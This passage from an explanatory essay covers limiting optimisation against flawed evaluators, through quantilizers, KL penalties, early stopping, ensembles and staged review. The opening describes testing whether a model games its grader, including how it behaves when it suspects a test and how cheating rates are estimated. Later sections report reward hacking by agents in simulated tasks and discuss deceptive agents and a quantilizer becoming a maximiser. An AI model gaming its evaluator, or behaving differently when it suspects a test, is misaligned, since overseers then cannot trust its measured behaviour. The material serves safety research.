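The next step is to change the model's beliefs about the grader and see whether its behaviour changes to match. An assessor who can train the model can use the document method, preferably on several checkpoints, because a gap that grows across checkpoints is easier to interpret than a gap measured at only one. An assessor who can only write prompts can vary the grading rule stated in the prompt, but should give little weight to good behaviour if the model appears to suspect a test.

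The results call for different responses:

- **The behaviour follows the grader.** The assessor should assume that the model will look for the evaluator's errors on tasks of this kind. An error rate measured on random plans will then be too optimistic.
- **The same trick appears whatever the grader rewards.** Correcting that fault in the evaluator and retraining may be enough, and the assessor can treat the trick as an ordinary error.
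- **Neither happens.** The model may not seek the grade, or the test may have failed to change its beliefs. The assessor can check by asking the model directly about the new grading rule, although models sometimes recall such a fact when asked and still fail to use it in a task.

An agent with a low cheating rate in tests could still cheat many times over thousands of tasks. If it never cheated in 84 independent runs, we could be 95% confident only that its rate in that setting was below about 3.6%. Vaid's 84 runs repeated 14 problems six times each, so they weren't fully independent and the upper limit is higher. The runs should also include whatever the agent will see in use, such as other agents' work and the verdicts on it, because a model that behaves well alone may not in a team.

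## Limit the strength of the search

A flawed evaluator usually still contains useful information, so designers seldom want to give up search. They can limit how far the search moves choices from ordinary behaviour, or improve the evaluator so that it stays reliable under a stronger search. Some limits cap the harm even if nobody knows where the evaluator goes wrong.

### A guarantee that doesn't depend on the evaluator

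In 2015 Jessica Taylor, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a system that picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, ranked by score. MIRI's summary of the proposal, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a base distribution that weights each action by how likely a person is to take it. With q = 1 the system imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it comes closer to always picking the highest-scoring plan that the base distribution can produce.

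The guarantee takes three steps.

1. Let B(p) be the probability of plan p under the base distribution and Q(p) its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction q and scales up the rest by 1/q, so Q(p) ≤ B(p)/q for every plan.
2. Let c(p) be the harm that plan p does, where c(p) is never negative.
3. The quantilizer's average harm is the sum of Q(p)c(p), which is at most 1/q times the sum of B(p)c(p). Its expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution.

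This argument does not depend on the evaluator's scores. If ordinary plans cause disaster one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes it at most one time in 10,000, even if the evaluator ranks every disastrous plan first.

A system can get the same cap by drawing 1,000 plans and picking at random from the ten with the highest scores, since no plan then becomes more than 100 times as probable. Best-of-100 has the same cap but selects plans with lower scores on average. If scores are normally distributed, its plans average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.67 for an exact quantilizer with q = 0.01. Taylor proved that quantilizers are optimal among strategies with the same limit on expected harm.

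The table adds rare disasters to the earlier example with normal distributions, in which the error has half the spread of true value. The added assumptions are that one base plan in a million is disastrous, that a disaster lowers a plan's true value by 10,000, and that the evaluator ranks disastrous plans above all others.

| Fraction q | Highest chance of disaster | Average true value without disasters | Average after expected disaster losses |
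|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.57 | 1.47 |
| 0.03 | 1 in 30,000 | 2.03 | 1.70 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 2.38 | 1.38 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 3.01 | −6.99 |

Stronger selection brings smaller and smaller gains, while the possible loss grows in proportion to 1/q. The calculation requires the rate of disasters under the base distribution, which is hard to establish. An assessor would need about three million plans without a disaster to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million. Such a record may exist for tasks that people have done for a long time, but not for new ones.

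Sriraman and Block's variant of best-of-n is also a quantilizer, with q = 1/M. They derive it by maximising the average score minus a penalty for raising any output's probability above M times its base level. The reward model scores the chosen output above a random one 95% of the time at M = 10 and 99.5% of the time at M = 100. The loss they allow for errors in the reward model is proportional to M, so raising M from 10 to 100 gains 4.5 percentage points but makes that loss ten times larger.

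### When imitation is safer

The guarantee assumes that the evaluator's errors matter only when it overrates a plan. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines other cases by splitting true performance into an explicit reward, which the system can compute, and an implicit reward, which it cannot. The base distribution comes from human demonstrations, whose implicit reward averages at least −k.

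- If the implicit reward is never positive, a quantilizer's true performance is at least its average explicit reward minus k/q, and no other strategy has a better guarantee.
- If the implicit reward has a lower limit but no upper one, either imitation or full optimisation has the best guarantee.
- If it has neither limit, only imitation has any guarantee. Huge hidden gains could offset huge hidden losses in the demonstrations, and selection could keep the losses while discarding the gains.

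Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks whose explicit reward differed from the real goal. In a driving task that rewarded being far to the right, an optimising agent stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish. In a hopping-robot task that rewarded leaning forward, the agent leaned until it fell over. In video pinball, the agent trapped the ball between two bumpers to collect points, which the designers did not want.

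The quantilizers beat full optimisation on all three tasks, but they beat imitation only on the hopping task, where q = 0.01 did much better. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only one where the theoretical guarantee applied. A quantilizer trained on examples has less data as q falls. With 380 recorded pinball games, the top 1% is about four games.

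Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) recommends quantilization if some fairly common actions are much better than average, and imitation otherwise. If only one base plan in a million is useful, selecting it requires making it a million times more likely than it is under the base distribution, which leaves almost no protection.

### What a long horizon does to the guarantee

A quantilizer that chooses whole plans can multiply a plan's probability by at most a fixed factor, however long the plan is. But an agent that has to react to events must choose again at each step. If it picks from the top half of its options at each of 20 steps, it can double a plan's probability 20 times, multiplying it by 1,048,576. A one-in-a-million disaster could then become nearly certain, so the guarantee gives no protection against it.

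How bad this is depends on how harm arises. If the harm from each action doesn't depend on the other actions, and the harms add up, picking from the top half at most doubles the total. The factor of a million applies when disaster requires a particular sequence of 20 ordinary-looking actions. This is consistent with MIRI's report that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

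Designers can divide the permitted factor among the steps. If the total factor is 100, an agent can pick from the top 79% of options at each of 20 steps, or the top 95.5% at each of 100 steps. Selection this weak has little effect on any one action, but the effect builds up over the plan.

The alignment researcher Jeremy Gillen suggests starting from the probabilities that a quantilizer would give to whole plans. The agent samples the first action from these, then the second given the first, and so on. This keeps the whole-plan guarantee without assuming that harms are separate. One commenter objected that an agent could rarely compute these step-by-step probabilities exactly for long plans. An approximation that is off by a factor of 1.1 at each step could be off by a factor of 6.7 after 20 steps.

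### Which base distribution?

Turner objects to quantilizers because somebody has to choose the base distribution and the threshold. He doubts that any threshold would yield mostly good plans if the base distribution were uniform over all plans.

A quantilizer picks at random from the top-scoring fraction of plans in a base distribution, so its risk depends on how common useful plans are there relative to bad plans that outscore them. Suppose that one random plan in a billion is useful and one in a million is a bad plan that outscores the useful ones. A quantilizer strict enough to exclude all other plans would pick a bad one 99.9% of the time. If the base distribution instead imitated competent people, so that one plan in 100 was useful, and the rate of bad plans stayed the same, the quantilizer would pick a bad plan only about one time in 10,000.

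Gillen agrees that a uniform distribution would be unsuitable, and proposes imitating people or using some other set of policies whose results the designers can evaluate. Language models make such imitation easier, but *Quantilizers and Generative Models* warns that sampling the actions of very capable agents is riskier because the sample is more likely to include the actions of deceptive ones. A commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than other optimisers when the imitated behaviour is itself safe and the task needs little filtering, and were never meant to make generative models safer.

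The base distribution also affects whether a quantilizer builds a more dangerous system, such as a maximiser, to do its work. A system that only has to reach a certain score might do this, but a quantilizer is unlikely to if the base distribution makes it very improbable. Gillen still considers the possibility that a quantilizer might build or become a maximiser a weakness, and he would add a penalty on plans that gain much more power than expected. Another commenter thought that quantilizers could be made stable in this respect.

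### Setting q from the evaluator's error

Taylor also showed how to set q from a measured error. Suppose the evaluator's scores differ from true value by at most k on average over the base distribution. In the worst case, all of this error comes from overrated plans in the top fraction q, where it averages k/q. The plans the quantilizer picks then have an average true value of at least their average score minus k/q. If even the q that maximises this bound guarantees less than doing nothing would achieve, the system should do nothing.

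Suppose, for example, that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The top fraction q has an average score of 1 − q/2, so the guarantee is 1 − q/2 − k/q, which is highest at q = √(2k).

| Average error k | Best q | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| 0.0002 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

Cutting the error to a quarter allows the system to select twice as strictly.

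Gillen's proposal replaces the single score with a learned probability distribution over how good each policy might be. It works as follows.

1. Test the distribution on ordinary policies of known value, and find an upper limit on its average surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability density it gave to the true value.
2. Work out how much larger the average surprise could become if selection made some policies up to 1/q times as probable.
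3. Consider every value function that stays within this larger limit, and find the way of choosing policies that does best under the worst of them.

The best rule for choosing a policy is often a quantilizer. But when the estimates are very noisy among the highest-scoring policies, the best rule excludes those policies and picks from the ones that score just below them. As the estimates improve, the system optimises harder.

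The simplest way to get the limit in step 1 is to hold back some test data. The number of tests matters for the simpler rule too. If errors lie between 0 and 1 and average 0.008 on 10,000 random plans, the true average could be as high as about 0.02 at 95% confidence, so the assessor should use q = 0.2 instead of 0.13.

Both calculations depend on the scale of value. Gillen's values lie between 0 and 1, so a fault on one plan in a million adds at most a millionth to the average error. If the faulty plan could instead lose 10,000, the fault would add 0.01 to the average, and 10,000 tests would probably miss it. An assessor should therefore set a separate limit for disasters.

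Another commenter pointed out that almost any method of restraining an optimiser is the best response to some worst case. Proving that a method is optimal therefore matters less than choosing a worst case that resembles the real danger. Someone else expected operators to be tempted to allow a little more optimisation each time, since each increase does little extra damage until one does a great deal. Gillen hoped that a q set by a formula would be less tempting to change than one set by hand, but conceded that people would still want to bypass the limit. Halving q ten times would multiply the permitted risk by 1,024.

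### KL penalties and early stopping

Developers more often limit a search with a penalty on KL divergence from the starting model. They maximise

λ × (average score) − KL divergence,

where λ sets how hard the system optimises. The best policy gives each plan a probability proportional to its base probability times e^(λU), the same rule as the adjustable search in the railway example.

A KL limit is looser than a quantilizer's cap because it restricts the average logarithm of the factors by which probabilities change, not the largest factor. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of log 100, or 4.6 nats, and can make a one-in-a-million disaster at most 100 times as likely, which is a probability of 0.01%. Another policy with the same divergence could raise that probability to 38%. For the same reason, a KL penalty can fail when errors are heavy-tailed.

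Bounding the scores narrows the gap. If they lie between 0 and 1, the best policy under the penalty makes no plan more than e^λ times as probable, so λ = 4.6 gives the same cap of 100. A partly trained model may exceed the cap, so designers can rely on λ to limit the worst case only if training comes close to the best policy.

Early stopping means ending training before true value falls. Gao and colleagues found that it worked about as well as a KL penalty in their experiments. It requires a trusted measure of true value during training, and choosing the checkpoint that scores best on that measure can favour one whose score is too high by chance. A developer who compares 50 checkpoints on the same noisy test and keeps the best should therefore measure that checkpoint again on new data.

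Marklund and colleagues interpret both methods as limiting how much an agent learns about its environment. They caution that a model trained this way and then frozen might still act as if it were pursuing a goal, and say that researchers have not yet established when such models are safe.

### Some search can beat both extremes

Marklund and colleagues also proved a result they call Goldilocks' Law. However few bits of information the designers can supply about their preferences, some evaluator within that limit, used at some strength λ, outperforms the best uninformed policy, meaning one chosen without information about the environment or the designers' preferences. The theorem assumes finitely many policies and outcomes, and that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out. Under the conditions of their earlier theorem, a full search with the same evaluator would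 end in catastrophe.

The theorem doesn't establish which evaluator will work, how to find λ or how large the improvement will be. It also doesn't guarantee that an existing evaluator will help at even one strength.

When the search is very weak, with λ just above zero, true value changes with λ at a rate equal to the covariance between score and true value under the base distribution. If the covariance is positive, a little search helps. In the railway example, with all four plans equally likely, the covariance is −0.01, so true value falls from the start.

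A better base distribution reverses this. Suppose that the crash has a probability of 1% and the other three plans have 33% each.

| Strength λ | Chance of a crash | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.66 |
| 5 | 3% | 0.79 |
| 9 | 6% | 0.82 |
| 20 | 18% | 0.73 |
| 50 | 82% | 0.16 |
| 100 | over 99% | 0.00 |

A quantilizer with q = 0.34 does better than any of these. It always picks either the best plan or the crash, and it crashes 3% of the time, for an average true value of 0.87. With q = 0.01 it would always crash, because the top 1% of the base distribution consists entirely of the crash. The fraction q must therefore be much larger than the share of plans that the evaluator falsely ranks at the top.

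### Making the evaluator withstand more

Pessimistic scoring lowers a plan's score when the score is uncertain. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) tested a way to do this without new labels. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers. The network predicts poorly for answers unlike those it was trained on, so they subtracted a multiple of its prediction error from the score.

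The researchers sampled up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open language model. They trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and also tested it on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). The table gives the percentage of correct answers at n = 512.

| How the system chose an answer | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
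|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Reward model with the penalty | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

With the reward model alone, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3% at a smaller n and then declined. The penalty removed most of that decline and raised the peak to 82.6%. Predicting the features of a random network instead was less effective. At n = 512, with the same weight on the penalty, it reached 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the method of Yu and colleagues.

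On the two unfamiliar sets, ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer worked best. The penalty therefore succeeded partly by overriding a reward model whose scores made the selection worse. Typical answers are often correct in mathematics, but a penalty on unusual answers would also lower the score of a novel solution. The experiment used random samples, so it does not show how well the penalty would work against an agent that was looking for errors in the corrected score.

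An ensemble scores each plan with several reward models and uses the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. If two models each overrate one plan in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both overrate the same plan only once in a million plans. If they share a tenth of their errors, this rises to about one in 10,000. The gain therefore depends on how different the models are, and an agent that aims for a high score can still search for plans that all of them overrate.

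In adversarial training, developers deliberately search for bad plans with high scores, have people label them, and retrain the evaluator to repair its faults. Yu and colleagues doubt that better reward models alone can solve the problem, because examples of good answers are much easier to collect than examples of every possible exploit.

An assessor can estimate how many faults remain by having two teams search separately. If one team finds 40 faults, the other finds 50, and 20 of these were found by both, the total is about 40 × 50 / 20 = 100. The teams have found 70 of them, which leaves about 30. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the faults that are easiest to find. Retraining can also create new faults, so the teams have to search again each time the evaluator is retrained.

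New human judgements can be collected on the plans the search reaches as it proceeds. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the agent ask about uncertain outcomes, that designers comment on what it does, and that it learn about their preferences from its surroundings. As with approval in MONA, the agent may have a reason to influence the people who judge it.

Designers can justify strengthening the search in stages if reviewers judge new outputs along the way. Suppose each stage makes no plan more than ten times as probable, and reviewers then judge a new sample. After four stages, a plan could be 10,000 times as probable as at the start, and the original guarantee has to account for that whole increase. Designers can treat the latest outputs as a new base distribution only if reviewers have checked enough of them to know that serious harm is still rare.

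### What a weaker search gives up

Dai worried that an agent that searches less will lose to a competitor that searches more. Turner thought that full search wastes effort and that it is wiser to close off large parts of the search space. Dai then asked whether the agent would still take the best plan in the remaining part, with some risk of finding a harmful one. Turner accepted that a risk remained.

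The earlier examples show when a stronger or a weaker search does better. With normally distributed errors and no other faults, the top-scoring plan among a million has an average true value of 4.35, while a quantilizer with q = 0.01 averages only 2.38, giving up nearly half the value. If the evaluator also overrates one plan in 10,000 by 10 points, the top-scoring plan among 100,000 averages only 1.3, while the quantilizer still averages about 2.36.

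Dai's worry still applies if competition rewards the score itself. A company judged on quarterly profit may beat a more careful rival for years with plans that raise profit and do hidden damage. The careful company would gain nothing from its restraint until regulators or customers measured that damage.

Limiting the search also takes computation. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has to draw about 100 plans for each choice. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that this yields too little optimisation to compete with larger models trained for longer. The reference entry *Quantilization* likewise calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. But designers lose little by keeping the search weak when an ordinary plan is good enough for the task.

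### A procedure for setting the limit

An assessor can set the limit as follows. The example is an agent that writes 20-step maintenance plans by imitating experienced engineers.

1. **Check the base distribution.** Three million past plans without a disaster put the rate below one in a million, provided that the agent imitates the engineers accurately.
2. **Check that search helps at all.** Judge a random sample of the agent's plans and confirm that score and true value have a clearly positive covariance. If they don't, use the base distribution without selection.
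3. **Limit the risk of disaster.** If the operators accept one disaster in 50,000 plans, selection may make no plan more than 20 times as probable.
4. **Limit the ordinary error.** If the average error is at most 0.02 and scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best q is 0.2, which is a factor of 5.
5. **Stay within the tested range.** If true value peaked at best-of-30 in tests, the factor should not exceed 30. The smallest of the three factors is 5, so that is the limit.
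6. **Count all the selection.** If users generate three plans and keep the one they like best, they use up a factor of 3. That leaves 1.67 for the agent, or q = 0.6. Training the plan generator on the evaluator's scores counts too.
7. **Allow for the horizon.** If the agent selects whole plans, it can use q = 0.6 directly. If it selects at each of 20 steps, it should pick from the top 97% each time.

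The operators should keep reviewing random samples of both chosen and unselected plans. Suppose that 1% of unselected plans contain a serious fault. With a total factor of 5, no more than about 5% of the chosen plans should contain one. If reviewers find 12%, either the total factor leaves out some selection or the agent no longer imitates the engineers accurately.

Other signs show that the limit is too loose even if the agent is obeying it:

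- Weakening the search leaves true value the same or improves it.
- The chosen plans score higher than any plan that people have checked.
- Separate evaluators disagree much more about the chosen plans than about ordinary ones.
- A stronger search produces a different kind of plan, and reviewers cannot explain why it scores so well.

A period without disasters is weak evidence that raising the limit is safe. After 1,000 plans without a disaster, the disaster rate could still be as high as three in 1,000, which is 150 times the rate the operators in the example agreed to accept.
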